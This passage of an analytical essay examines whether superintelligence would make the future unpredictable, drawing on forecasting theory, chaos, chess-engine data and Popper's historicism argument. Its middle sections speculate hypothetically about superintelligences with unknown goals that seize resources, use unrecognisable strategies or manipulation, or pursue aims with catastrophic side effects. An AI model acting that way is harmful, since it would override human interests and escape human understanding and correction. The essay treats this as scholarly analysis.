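The method is harder to apply to a singularity, mainly because there is no obvious reference. Meteorologists can compare next November with many past ones, but nobody has a record of past worlds with superintelligence. One candidate is the assumption that things will stay much as they are. If the world then changes drastically, this reference will do so badly that almost any forecast will look skillful beside it. Suppose the reference gives each of many possible upheavals a 10 percent chance and three quarters of them happen. Its Brier score is 0.61. A person who knows nothing and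 answers 50 percent every time scores 0.25, which is a skill of 0.59 relative to the reference. Anyone who claims that something will be unpredictable after a singularity therefore has to name the reference in advance, and preferably one that does not assume the singularity won't happen.

Petchey and colleagues describe a further complication they call a blind spot. Forecasts usually get worse with lead time, but sometimes they get worse and then better again. Their example is the chance that an animal population will fall below a dangerously low level, which ecologists can sometimes estimate confidently for the near and distant future but not for the period between. Similarly, the path of a marble dropped into a bowl is hard to predict after a few bounces, but the marble will end up at the bottom. Forecasts with a blind spot regain skill at lead times longer than the one at which they first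 lose it. Someone might likewise be unable to foresee the years just after superintelligence and still have good grounds for a forecast about the centuries after that, so it would be wrong to call such a future unpredictable "beyond" the transition without saying how far beyond.

### How quickly errors grow

Vinge's argument concerns minds greater than our own, but prediction horizons also occur in systems that contain no minds at all. In a chaotic system, fixed rules determine everything that happens, yet two almost identical starting states soon lead to very different results. If a small error grows exponentially at a rate λ, known as the Lyapunov exponent, then the forecast stays useful for a time given by:

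horizon = (1/λ) × ln(tolerated error ÷ initial error)

Suppose errors double every two days and we can tolerate an error a thousand times as large as the one we start with. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, so the horizon is about 20 days. Measuring the starting state ten times more accurately adds a little over three doublings, or less than seven days. Each further tenfold improvement adds only the same amount, but with enough of them we could extend the horizon to any date.

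Some systems may be even harder to predict. Brisch and Kantz (2019), in *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems*, note that small structures in the atmosphere change faster than large ones. A cloud lasts for minutes or hours, while a high-pressure system lasts for days. Errors in the small structures therefore grow faster, and then spread to the large ones. If the growth rate rises steeply enough as errors shrink, each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before, and the forecast can never reach beyond a fixed limit. Brisch and Kantz fitted a curve of this kind to published results from an American weather model, reading the points off a graph, and found a limit of 15 to 16 days.

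With the fitted values, an initial error one tenth of the maximum gives a horizon of about 12.2 days. Cutting the error to a hundredth of the maximum extends the horizon to 15.0 days, and cutting it to a thousandth extends it only to 15.7. As the initial error approaches zero, the horizon approaches 15.9 days. This is the closest thing in ordinary science to a strict limit on foresight, and it applies to a system whose basic physics is well understood.

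Even so, forecasters have found it hard to say where the limit is. Buizza and Leutbecher recount that estimates of how long errors take to double fell from five days in 1966 to three in 1969, about two in 1982 and as little as a day and a half in 2002. Although faster error growth by itself should have shortened the forecast horizon, useful forecasts reached further ahead over the same decades because models and observations improved and forecasters learned to give probabilities instead of a single answer.

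Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used the AI weather model GraphCast to challenge the traditional two-week limit on forecasting. For 732 start times in 2020, they repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions to bring the model's forecasts closer to the weather that had actually followed. The adjustments reduced the average error at ten days by 86 percent. In 61 cases that they adjusted over a longer period, forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns were still measurably better than the unadjusted ones at 33 days.

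No forecaster could have done this at the time, because the method uses knowledge of the outcome. Some of the adjustment also compensated for errors in GraphCast, since the error fell by at most 21 percent when Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting conditions to a different AI model. This version of GraphCast also works on a coarse grid that leaves out the small structures on which Brisch and Kantz's argument depends, so the experiment does not refute them. It does show that, at least for this model, a forecast can stay on course for about a month from some starting conditions. Specialists can still dispute how far ahead the weather is predictable, even though they can test thousands of forecasts a year, so we should be wary of confident claims about how far ahead we can predict civilization.

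Economists have found the same mathematics in models of markets. Sandberg describes a model by Hamacher in which the quantity of a product on sale determines its price, and the price then determines how much suppliers bring to market next time. Depending on how supply and demand respond, prices may settle down, cycle or become chaotic. When they are chaotic, uncertainty about the present grows exponentially and produces a prediction horizon. Hamacher found that such horizons became more likely as he changed the model to represent new products replacing old ones. Because this can happen without any participant being superhuman or even clever, an inability to predict the future is weak evidence that a greater intelligence is responsible.

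### A wall or a receding horizon?

The limit on weather forecasts moves with the forecaster. If she can see 20 days ahead today, she can see 20 days ahead tomorrow, and the last visible day is one day later. Chislenko's Concept Horizon also recedes as we advance. Vinge's opaque wall would instead stay at a fixed date T, so the horizon at time t would be T − t, shrinking by a year every year. People 5 years before the wall could see only 5 years ahead.

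This lets us measure how a forecaster's horizon changes over time. If she could see ten years ahead in 2000 and still sees ten years ahead in 2020, she has not met a wall. If her horizon fell from ten years to five over the same period, her foresight has become worse, but the last year she can see has still moved from 2010 to 2025. That year stays fixed only if her horizon shrinks by a full year every year. A shrinking horizon therefore does not by itself show that there is a wall.

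A horizon measured in years could shrink if foresight is limited by how much things change rather than by how much time passes. Petchey and colleagues suggest that ecologists could state some horizons in terms of change, for instance by saying that they can usefully forecast a species' numbers for up to 5°C of warming. The faster the warming, the sooner such forecasts would stop being useful.

Suppose we can foresee society's future over a fixed number of doublings of some measure of technology, x. Exponential growth alone then doesn't reduce how many years ahead we can see, because every doubling takes the same time. If x doubles every ten years and we can see three doublings ahead, we can always see 30 years ahead, however advanced technology becomes.

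Under hyperbolic growth, the forecasting horizon shrinks to zero as the singularity approaches. Let x = 1/(T − t), which becomes infinite at time T, and suppose we can forecast only three doublings of x ahead. Each doubling halves the time remaining before T, so three doublings leave an eighth of it. At 40 years before T, three doublings take us to 5 years before T, so the horizon is 35 years. At 4 years before T, they take us to half a year before it, so the horizon is 3.5 years. The last date we can forecast gets closer to T but never passes it.

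Foreseeing more doublings hardly helps. Starting 40 years before T, ten doublings would take us to within about two weeks of T, and no finite number would take us past it. So under this rule about foresight, hyperbolic growth does make T a limit on how far ahead we can predict.

The rule is an assumption, and there are reasons to doubt it. It can apply only to things that depend on x in ways nobody understands, which excludes x itself, because the equation gives its path. Many things hardly depend on x. For example, a rapid improvement in computers will not make eclipses harder to predict. For things that do depend on x, a fixed number of doublings is the simplest guess, but there is no particular reason for the number to stay the same as the technology changes.

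Growth must also stay hyperbolic all the way to T, which real growth cannot do. According to Sandberg, several researchers found that human population had followed such a curve, with its own date for reaching infinity, but that it has departed from the curve since 1970. A later version of the model removed the infinity by accounting for how fast people can reproduce. If growth slows before T, doublings take longer again, and under the same rule the horizon, which had been shrinking, lengthens.

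### Four kinds of not knowing

So far, "unpredictable" has meant that forecasts do no better than a reference forecast. People can fail to beat the reference for different reasons, and not all of these reasons support Vinge's conclusion.

A forecaster can understand a process well and still have zero skill at predicting single events. If she knows that a coin is fair, the best forecast she can give for heads on the next toss is 50 percent. The reference forecast is also 50 percent, so her skill is zero, even though she knows the odds and can predict that about half of a thousand tosses will be heads.

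Someone who draws from a bag of red and black balls in unknown proportions is worse off than someone who knows the odds, but he knows the possible outcomes and learns more about the proportions with each draw. Much of the argument over when superintelligence will arrive is similar, since the participants can describe the event but disagree about how probable it is by a given date. Superintelligence may arrive only once, however, in which case they have less to learn from than someone who can keep drawing.

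Unawareness is not having thought of a possibility at all. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson (2021) call the general condition "limited awareness" and the discovery of new possibilities "awareness growth." Someone choosing a career may weigh the pay, the hours and the prestige but never think of something that turns out to matter greatly. She has not assigned it any probability, even a low one, and considering the possibilities on her list more carefully will not add it.

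Yet she may know that her list is incomplete. Steele and Stefánsson point out that awareness growth always takes us by surprise, but that people seem to learn in which situations they are more or less likely to experience it. A traveler in an unfamiliar country, for example, expects many more new possibilities than a commuter on the way to work. A forecaster can use this kind of knowledge by reserving some probability for "something I haven't thought of." If she gives this 40 percent and it happens, her forecast was partly right and can be scored, even though she could not have said what was coming.

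This is probably the most plausible reading of what Vinge said about science fiction writers. They could tell that their lists of possible futures were becoming inadequate, but they could not complete them. This reading supports the view that the details of life after superintelligence will surprise us, but not the claim that we can predict nothing, because an incomplete list of possibilities can still include the right answer to a broad question, such as whether energy use will rise.

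The last kind is the inability to understand something even when told about it, so the missing possibility could not go on the list at all. Vinge's goldfish has this inability, whereas his visitor from the past is merely unaware. Humans face a milder version in what the philosopher Laurie Paul calls transformative experiences. Becoming a parent is the usual example. According to *Transformative Experience* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, other people's testimony cannot tell you what it will be like to be you after you have a child.

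Philosophers disagree about how to classify such cases. Paul argues that the principles of rational choice give no guidance in these decisions. Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative Experience, Awareness Growth, and the Limits of Rational Planning*, reply that they are best seen as decisions in which we expect our awareness to grow, which would make them a form of unawareness that we can foresee. Either way, future parents, unlike the goldfish, will understand once they have had the experience. If superintelligence is like parenthood, people who live through the transition may come to understand it, as Moravec expected, but if we are like the goldfish, they won't.

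Even then, as Bostrom and Finney argued, some prediction may remain possible. Future parents, for example, can be fairly sure that they will sleep less. Nielsen noted the converse, that we can understand a thing without being able to predict it, just as the gambler with the coin understands the toss but can't predict how it will land.

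## Does an intelligence greater than ours put the future beyond prediction?

A chaotic market can be unpredictable even if nobody in it is clever, so Vinge needs a reason to think that greater intelligence in particular would make the future unpredictable. The usual reason is a comparison with Deep Blue. Anyone who could predict the program's every move could play as well as it does by making the same moves, and the same should hold for a superintelligence's decisions.

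This argument is sound, with a few restrictions. But the event horizon thesis is about the whole world after superintelligence, and the argument's conclusion covers only the exact choices of a single agent.

### The argument as a proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, states the argument as a proof by contradiction. By unpredictability he means that we cannot "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions a system will take to achieve its objectives, even if we know its final goals. The proof runs as follows:

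1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. The person is therefore as smart as the superintelligence.
4. By definition, a superintelligence is smarter than any person. This is a contradiction, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

The supposition is very demanding. Someone who correctly predicts 99 percent of a superintelligence's decisions can't make all the same decisions, and may be far less capable if the remaining 1 percent includes all the brilliant ones. The proof doesn't rule such a person out. Yampolskiy accepts this, writing that better-than-random statistical prediction may still be possible and that unpredictability only limits how well it can do. The proof doesn't show where that limit lies.

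The step from predicting decisions to making them is plausible, and chess research has come close to demonstrating it. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a neural network that learned to approximate Stockfish 16, a chess program far stronger than any human, without searching through possible continuations as Stockfish does. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), the network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games on the website Lichess. It became a strong player roughly by learning to predict Stockfish, though it did not fully match Stockfish's strength.

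But a person can also know what an agent will do without having worked it out. A patient whose surgeon explains an operation beforehand may be able to predict every stage of it without being as good a surgeon. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, therefore limits its claim about chess programs to prediction without the aid of a machine. A commenter on the entry objects that someone could predict Deep Blue's exact moves by working through its computations by hand, but the prediction would come long after the move, too late to be useful.

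The argument shows, then, that nobody can predict all of a superintelligence's decisions in time by unaided judgment. But forecasters will probably have other machines to help them. They might also be able to ask the superintelligence what it will do, though the answer would be useful only if it were honest.

Arbital adds the restriction that the domain must be too complicated for perfect play. In tic-tac-toe, a superintelligence would do no better than a careful child, and the child could list the moves it might sensibly make. Even in chess, a player sometimes has only one legal move. Many decisions outside games are equally easy to predict because one option is plainly better than the rest.

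The argument also applies to any difference in ability. Most of us can't predict every decision a good engineer makes, but we can predict that the engineer's bridge will stand up. If a gap in ability were enough to make the future unknowable, the future would always have been unknowable to most people, because some people have always been cleverer than others.

Yampolskiy mentions Rice's theorem as a related result. Under this theorem, no single procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a certain nontrivial way. The theorem applies to stupid programs as well as clever ones, and programmers can still prove things about particular programs, so it gives no special reason to expect superintelligence to be unpredictable.

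Even if we can't predict a superintelligence's exact actions, the event horizon thesis also requires that the features of the world we want to predict depend on those actions. In chess, the feature people care about most is who wins, and that hardly depends on which exact moves a much stronger player chooses.

### Vingean uncertainty

Chess players have ratings on a scale named after Arpad Elo. Regan (2026), in *Chess Research and Public Interests*, puts a bright beginner at 1000, a master at 2200 and a player of world championship caliber at 2800. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is:

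expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Chess players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A rating gap of 400 points raises the stronger player's expected score to 0.91, and a gap of 800 points raises it to 0.99. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* gives Stockfish's rating in April 2026 as 3652. Against a champion rated 2800, its expected score would be about 0.993. This figure is only approximate, because programs earn their ratings mainly by playing one another. But a spectator who barely knows the rules can predict the result with great confidence, although even the champion can't predict all the moves that lead to it.

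Vingean uncertainty is the state of being unsure what a more capable agent will do while being fairly sure what it will achieve. Suppose you play chess against Stockfish and, before each of its moves, write down how probable you think each legal move is. You then play a second machine that picks its moves at random, using the probabilities you would assign to Stockfish's moves. In any position, you have the same expectations about the next move of both opponents. Yet you expect to lose to Stockfish and would have a fair chance against the random machine.

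The difference is in how you interpret surprises. If Stockfish makes a move you thought unlikely, you conclude that the move is probably better than it looks, but if the random machine makes the same move, you conclude that it drew a bad one. You believe that Stockfish chooses its moves because they help it win, and no list of probabilities for single moves includes that belief.

Weaker players can predict more of a strong program's moves than the argument might suggest. Someone who tries to play the best move is in effect guessing what a strong program would play, so we can count how often the guess is right. Regan and Haworth (*Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, 2011) did this for games from 2006 to 2009 between players of nearly equal rating, using the program Rybka 3. They left out the first eight turns of each game and positions in which one side was more than three pawns ahead. The last column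 below comes from the Elo formula.

| Players' rating | Moves that matched Rybka's first choice | Expected score of a 2700-rated opponent against them |
|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 56.3% | 0.50 |
| 2500 | 53.1% | 0.76 |
| 2300 | 50.3% | 0.91 |
| 2100 | 47.7% | 0.97 |
| 1900 | 45.0% | 0.99 |

Weaker players match fewer of the program's moves, while the result of a game against a 2700-rated opponent becomes more certain. An 800-point rating gap turns an even contest into a near-certain defeat, but it lowers the share of matching moves by only about 11 percentage points. That share falls by roughly three percentage points for every 200 points of rating, which fits Yampolskiy's rule of thumb that surprise is proportionate to the difference in intelligence.

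Regan and Haworth limited how far ahead Rybka searched, and estimated that it then played at a rating of only about 2650 to 2700. Regan's seminar notes, *CSE702 Week 2+*, use Stockfish 16, which is clearly superhuman. At the 2024 Chess Olympiad, the group of players with an average rating of 2770 chose the same move as Stockfish 65 percent of the time, though this figure was somewhat out of line with those for weaker groups. That rate is higher than the one for Rybka even though Stockfish is much stronger, perhaps because today's players train with such programs. So it isn't clear that moves always become harder to guess as the agent choosing them improves.

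Exact and consistent prediction is much harder. A player who matches 56.3 percent of a program's moves has about a one in ten billion chance of matching 40 in a row, if each match is independent of the others. Programs of similar strength also predict each other poorly over that many moves. Regan (2023), in *Should These Quantities Be Linear?*, reports that the top programs agree on the best move only 75 to 80 percent of the time at the settings he uses. At 75 percent, the chance of 40 matches in a row is about one in 100,000.

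A stronger player can also fail to predict a weaker player's exact moves. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), the chess program Leela matched the moves of human players at most 46 percent of the time. One version matched 40 percent whether the humans were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. Leela was choosing good moves, so a program built to imitate people might do better. Still, failing to predict an agent's exact choices is poor evidence that the agent is smarter than we are.

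### What could we predict without matching the agent?

If we know what a capable agent is trying to achieve, we can predict that it will probably succeed. Suppose we are 90 percent sure of a system's goal, and it achieves whatever goal it has 99 percent of the time. We should then be about 89 percent sure of the outcome, or 90 percent if the system becomes so capable that it never fails. Almost all of our uncertainty is about the goal, and making the system smarter does not add to that uncertainty.

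Bostrom built a forecast on this idea in his 1998 commentary. He argued that people will create the first superintelligences, or become them, and so should be able to influence the superintelligences' values. With very advanced technology, superintelligences could make the world conform to those values. A forecaster could therefore list the values that influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence appears. Each value defines an attractor, a state of the world that contains as much as possible of the thing valued. Bostrom called this the track hypothesis because events, once on a track toward one of these attractors, would continue to its end.

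Under this hypothesis, the distant future depends largely on people before the transition, whom we understand much better than superintelligences. But it has several weak points. Bostrom acknowledged that the creators could make a serious mistake and produce a superintelligence with values they did not intend, and that it might be hard to work out which arrangement of matter would best satisfy a given value. Most people also value many things and have never decided how to trade them off, so it may be unclear which state of the world would best satisfy their values. And if several superintelligences with different values share power, the result may be a compromise that none of them would have produced alone.

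Some predictions don't require knowing an agent's final goal. Energy, materials and computing power are useful for almost any large project, so agents with very different final goals are likely to seek them, an idea called instrumental convergence. Yampolskiy quotes an illustration from Arbital in which we find a giant alien machine with hard metal pipes and superconducting cables. We could guess that the cables carry power efficiently, and that an intelligent designer put them there, without knowing what the aliens used the power for.

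Bostrom's most specific prediction seems to depend on similar reasoning. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Almost anyone who wants a great deal of something can make more of it with the resources of many stars.

Yampolskiy goes further and claims that instrumental goals are universal and that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on them. This is too strong, because a system whose only aim is to prove one theorem and then switch itself off has little use for vast resources. Instrumental convergence is a reasonable default assumption when we know nothing else about an agent's goals, but it is a better guide to what the agent will seek than to how much of it the agent will take.

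Competition could also make agents predictable. Bostrom doubted that there would be many independent, competing superintelligences, but thought that if there were, we could use economic reasoning to predict some of their behavior. For example, if energy were much cheaper in one place than in another, traders would buy it where it was cheap and sell it where it was expensive until the price difference was no greater than the cost of moving it. We can predict this without knowing what anyone wants the energy for. The prediction fails if one agent controls the supply, or if the competitors merge, as Vinge imagined that superhuman minds might do.

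Nielsen pointed to physical limits, such as the speed of light, that constrain every agent whatever its goals. He also pointed to limits from mathematics. For example, the problem called Succinct Circuit Value is to find the output of a circuit, which may be enormous, from a short description of it. Computer scientists have proved that neither an ordinary computer nor a quantum computer can solve this problem efficiently. A superintelligence could solve small cases, but larger ones would soon require more time and space than it could have. Such proofs are much safer guides than a record of failed attempts, because a smarter mathematician may succeed where we failed but can't refute a valid proof.

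Nielsen conceded that such constraints were arguably not very interesting, but they can limit what can be achieved, as chess may illustrate. In the notes for a 2025 seminar, *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday*, Regan suggests that the best programs, with a little randomness added, could plausibly score at least 25 percent against any opponent. If so, the Elo formula implies that no player can be rated more than about 200 points above them. We could then predict that even a superintelligence would score at most about 75 percent against them, even if we could not predict its moves.

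We may also be able to predict a system's large-scale features even when we can't predict its details. A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule about their neighbors. Some automata are computationally irreducible, which means that the only way to find their state after a million steps is to run all million steps. Yampolskiy quotes a finding by Israeli and Goldenfeld that some irreducible systems are still predictable at a coarse level. They built simpler automata that reproduced the large-scale behavior of the originals while ignoring small-scale details.

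This refutes the general claim that if we can't predict a system's details, we can't predict anything about it. But it doesn't show that societies are like these automata. The cells in an automaton don't try to control the large-scale pattern, whereas a superintelligence might care about the totals we hoped would be easy to forecast, such as the size of the human population, and change them on purpose. We would then need to know its goals, or at least the limits on its power, to predict even the totals.

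### Unknown goals and unrecognizable strategies

Forecasting is unusually easy in chess because we know the program's goal, the rules limit what it can do, and the result we want to predict is the one the program is built to achieve. Each of these advantages may be missing outside the game.

Knowing that a superintelligence will probably achieve its goals does little to help us predict the future if we don't know what those goals are. Yampolskiy points out that even the people who set a system's goal may be able to state it only in abstract terms, such as making the world better. One system with that goal might fill the earth with happy people, while another might decide that the world would be better with fewer people. Under Vingean uncertainty, we could be confident that either system would succeed without knowing which one we had built.

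We may not know the rules either. Researchers call an agent cognitively uncontainable if humans can't conceive of all the strategies it might use. In the strong form, according to an Arbital passage that Yampolskiy quotes, the agent has options that we "wouldn't understand even if we caught a glimpse of them in advance." It knows facts that we don't, so we couldn't tell that its plan would work. If a tenth-century general had captured an enemy's plan to win a war by digging up a certain heavy ore, he would have seen no reason to worry. Unlike Vinge's goldfish, he could have understood the plan if someone had patiently taught him nuclear physics, but he would have lost the war before he learned enough.

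One argument for expecting strong uncontainability is that some domains are complicated and only partly known. In human psychology, for example, people have often been surprised by newly discovered ways to manipulate them. Another argument appeals to history. People in the tenth century could not have anticipated the methods of the twentieth, although they had the same kind of brain as people in the twentieth. We have no special reason to think that ours is the first generation to know the true laws of nature, so we should treat even what we believe to be physical limits with some caution. But the historical argument doesn't require a greater intelligence, and in that respect it resembles Karl Popper's argument that nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge.

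We can still predict some limits on a greater intelligence. Chemists understand their subject well enough to be confident that no agent, however smart, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. People can also learn some superhuman ideas. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, which had taught itself to play at a superhuman level. Four top grandmasters studied the concepts and became better at solving positions that illustrated them. AlphaZero was therefore not strongly uncontainable with respect to those concepts. But the study had only four participants, and they already knew all the rules of chess, whereas an agent in the open world could use rules that nobody has discovered.

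Even if we know that an agent will win, we may know little about what the world will look like afterward. A chess player doesn't much care where the pieces stand at checkmate, but we would care a great deal about the corresponding details of our own future. Suppose a superintelligence aims to eliminate malaria. From that goal alone, we can predict that malaria will disappear, but not whether the agent will use a vaccine, exterminate mosquitoes or exterminate the human hosts. Yampolskiy observes that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state, and that most of them have unwanted side effects.

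We can therefore foresee more of the future when a superintelligence's goal covers more of the world. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. If we knew it had this goal, we would know roughly what the distant future would contain. If its only goal were instead to eliminate malaria, almost everything else about the future would depend on the means it chose, which are what we are worst at predicting. If those means had large side effects, the world could be much less predictable than under the park-bench goal, even though eliminating malaria is a more modest aim.

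### Predicting an agent from its past behavior

If we can't be sure what goals or beliefs an agent has, we might try to infer its future behavior from its past. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out mathematically how far this can succeed. In the paper, an observer knows what an agent is trying to maximize and has seen what follows from each of its possible decisions in one environment. The agent has accurate beliefs about the effects of its decisions in that environment, and it always chooses what it expects to work best. After the environment changes, the agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if she can rule out all but one.

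In Bellot and colleagues' main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. Doctors then want to use it for patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a set level. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the disease that perfectly fit everything the observer has seen. In one, A will succeed for 20 percent of the new patients and B for 80 percent. In the other, A will succeed for 80 percent and B for 40 percent. The observer can't tell which model the AI has learned, so she can't tell which treatment it will choose, although she knows its goal exactly.

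Her observations still narrow the possible values of the AI's estimate of B's advantage over A, from between −1 and 1 to between −0.4 and 0.8. To rule out a treatment, she would need a range entirely on one side of zero. She is more likely to get one if the new circumstances were already common in the original environment. Observing the AI in several environments also narrows the range.

One of their results is especially relevant to a world after superintelligence. If the agent learns that part of its environment has changed, but has no information about how, the observer cannot rule out any decision, however much of the agent's past behavior she has seen. This result applies equally to an agent much simpler than the observer, so it does not vindicate the event horizon thesis, which depends on superior intelligence. It also assumes that the observer knows only the agent's behavior. The agent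 can become more predictable if both of them receive information about the new environment, or if the observer knows something about how the agent represents causes and effects. Bellot and colleagues therefore take their results as a reason to design AI systems with known models of the world, or to find out what models existing systems have learned.

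## Does the growth of knowledge already make deep change unpredictable?

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of human history, because discoveries keep changing how people live and nobody can know a discovery before someone makes it. His argument would hold even if no machine ever became intelligent. If Popper was right, the Romans could not predict their future either, and our inability to predict ours is no sign that a singularity is coming.

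### Popper's argument

Popper was attacking historicism, by which he meant the view that social scientists should aim to predict history and can do so by finding its laws or trends. One of his main targets was Karl Marx, who held that capitalism must give way to socialism. As McDonough (2021) explains in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, Popper reduced his case to five steps:

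1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of human history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore, we cannot predict the future course of human history.
4. Therefore, there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Therefore, historicists are attempting something impossible.

McDonough's example is Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because population was growing and resources were limited. Malthus could not know what people would later learn about producing food. But he could have allowed for better farming with a rough idea of how fast harvests would grow, without knowing about specific improvements such as the chemistry of fertilizer.

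Popper found the claim that we can't predict the growth of knowledge convincing on its own. If knowledge grows at all, he wrote, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow." The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* illustrates this with the internet. If someone in 1957 had clearly understood what the internet would be and how it would work, that idea would have been part of the knowledge of 1957.

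Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's remark is true only by definition. A professor might tell his students that they won't know some of the answers on an exam, because it is impossible to know the answers to questions you don't know the answers to. His reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Similarly, Popper's remark doesn't show that people in the future will know anything we don't.

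The objection is correct, but it weakens Popper's argument only slightly. Past generations learned a great deal that nobody had anticipated, and the article accepts that this will probably continue. Popper can therefore use experience to support the premise that knowledge will grow, though he can no longer claim to have refuted historicism by logic alone. A more serious difficulty is that we may be able to predict many things about a discovery without knowing its content.

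### Can a predictor predict itself?

Popper admitted that his remark about tomorrow's knowledge was not a proof. In *The Open Universe* (1982), he published a more technical argument that no scientist or calculating machine can use scientific methods to predict its own future results.

In a simplified version of the argument, a machine tries on Monday to work out every result it will first reach on Friday. If it succeeds before Friday, it will not first reach those results on Friday. If it doesn't succeed until Friday, it hasn't predicted anything. Popper extended this conclusion to groups of people, writing in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* that "no society can predict, scientifically, its own future states of knowledge." If a forecaster works out next year's physics now, her society already has that physics, because she is a member of it.

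Popper's argument limits only what a predictor can know about itself. A faster machine running the same program could produce by Tuesday the results that a slower one reaches on Friday. A teacher can say in September what her pupils will know by June, and a visitor from a society with wheels could predict that a society without them will eventually invent them. So the argument gives no reason to doubt that a superintelligence outside human society could predict what human scientists will discover, though it could not predict its own discoveries.

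An outside predictor may also have to keep its forecasts secret. Ismael, in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, considers a device that acts against any prediction it receives about its own behavior. Such a device is physically possible. A simple example is a lamp that switches on when it receives the forecast "off" and off when it receives "on." Even an observer who knew the position and momentum of every particle in a deterministic universe could not give the lamp a correct forecast, though she could still write one down and seal it in an envelope.

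Like the lamp, people sometimes respond to a prediction in a way that makes it false. McDonough suggests that Marx helped to defeat his own prediction by publishing it, because capitalists could read about the weaknesses of capitalism and correct them.

But a forecaster can often allow for such reactions. Suppose a high forecast of election turnout makes people complacent, so that actual turnout is 90 percent minus half the published forecast. A forecast of 80 percent would then produce a turnout of 50 percent, but a forecast of 60 percent would be exactly right. No such forecast exists for the lamp, because it has only two states and always ends up in the one the forecaster didn't name. Public forecasts of human affairs are therefore harder than secret ones, but they aren't always self-defeating.

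### The invention of the wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre developed Popper's argument in *After Virtue* (1981), using an example he credited to Popper. Two people are talking in the Old Stone Age, and one predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. His companion asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes a rim, spokes, a hub and an axle, then realizes that nobody will invent the wheel in the future because he has just invented it by describing it.

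This rules out forecasting the content of a new concept before anyone has it, but not forecasting that people will solve a problem. Before anyone had thought of the wheel, someone tired of dragging logs could have predicted that people would find an easier way to move heavy loads, and that trade would then reach further. He could also have guessed roughly when they would find it, perhaps from how often his people improved their other tools.

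The wheel is also an unusual invention, because once someone has the idea, building it takes only carpentry. People can describe a machine that carries passengers through the air without knowing how to build one. Mises Wire mentions people who predicted television at the start of the twentieth century without understanding how to make a set. A forecast of an invention defeats itself only if it is detailed enough to count as making the invention. Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine was far less detailed, because he left the design to others.

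We can forecast theoretical discoveries in the same way. A mathematician may expect someone to settle a famous conjecture within twenty years, and may even give odds that it is true, with no idea how the proof will go.

However, forecasts of this kind require a problem that people already recognize. Nobody in 1800 could have predicted that physicists would learn to correct errors in a quantum computer, because nobody had the concept of a quantum computer. This is a case of unawareness, but the effects of such a discovery may still fall into familiar categories. For example, a treatment nobody can yet imagine, for a disease nobody has identified, would still show up in life expectancy figures.

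MacIntyre thought new concepts were only one of four sources of unpredictability in human affairs. *Secular Stories Part 3*, in The North American Anglican, lists the others as the unexpected actions of individuals and groups, the game-like character of social life, and pure contingency, in which a detail too small for anyone to take into account affects the outcome. None of these requires advanced technology, and all presumably existed in the Stone Age.

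### From unpredictable knowledge to unpredictable history

Even if nobody can predict the content of future knowledge, history may still be partly predictable. Popper's premise is that knowledge strongly influences history, but other factors could still determine much of it.

Suppose that a country's energy use in fifty years is the sum of two parts. One depends on things we can know today and the other on discoveries that nobody has made yet, and the two vary independently. A forecaster gets the knowable part exactly right and assumes an average value for the rest. If we measure her skill with squared errors, against a reference that always gives the overall average, it is:

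skill = V(known) ÷ (V(known) + V(new))

Here V is the variance, which measures how much each part differs across possible futures. If new discoveries account for a third of the total variance, her skill is about 0.67. Her skill falls to zero only if they account for all of it.

Popper partly conceded this. According to *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he wrote that his argument refutes the prediction of historical developments only "to the extent to which they may be influenced" by growing knowledge. This qualification makes the conclusion much more plausible but also much weaker, because we then have to ask how far new knowledge could affect each development.

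Some features of the future will hold whatever anyone discovers. Everyone who will be 70 in fifty years is about 20 today, so the number of 70-year-olds then cannot exceed the number of 20-year-olds now. A new drug or weapon could change how many of them survive, but could not raise the number above that limit.

Most trends are less secure than this. Popper insisted that a trend is not a law, because it may change or reverse when the conditions behind it change. This is a good reason not to treat a trend as inevitable, as he thought Marx had done. But even without a law of history, a forecaster may still do better than the reference by extending a trend and giving sensible odds of its ending.

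Mises Wire argues that Popper's argument, if it works, shows only that we can't know all the important developments in future history. We might still know some, and the end of capitalism, which Marx predicted, could be one of them. A follower of Popper might answer that some unforeseen discovery could always rescue capitalism. That is true, but a forecast isn't worthless just because it could be wrong. The follower would need to show that such a discovery is likely enough to cancel out whatever evidence the Marxist has.

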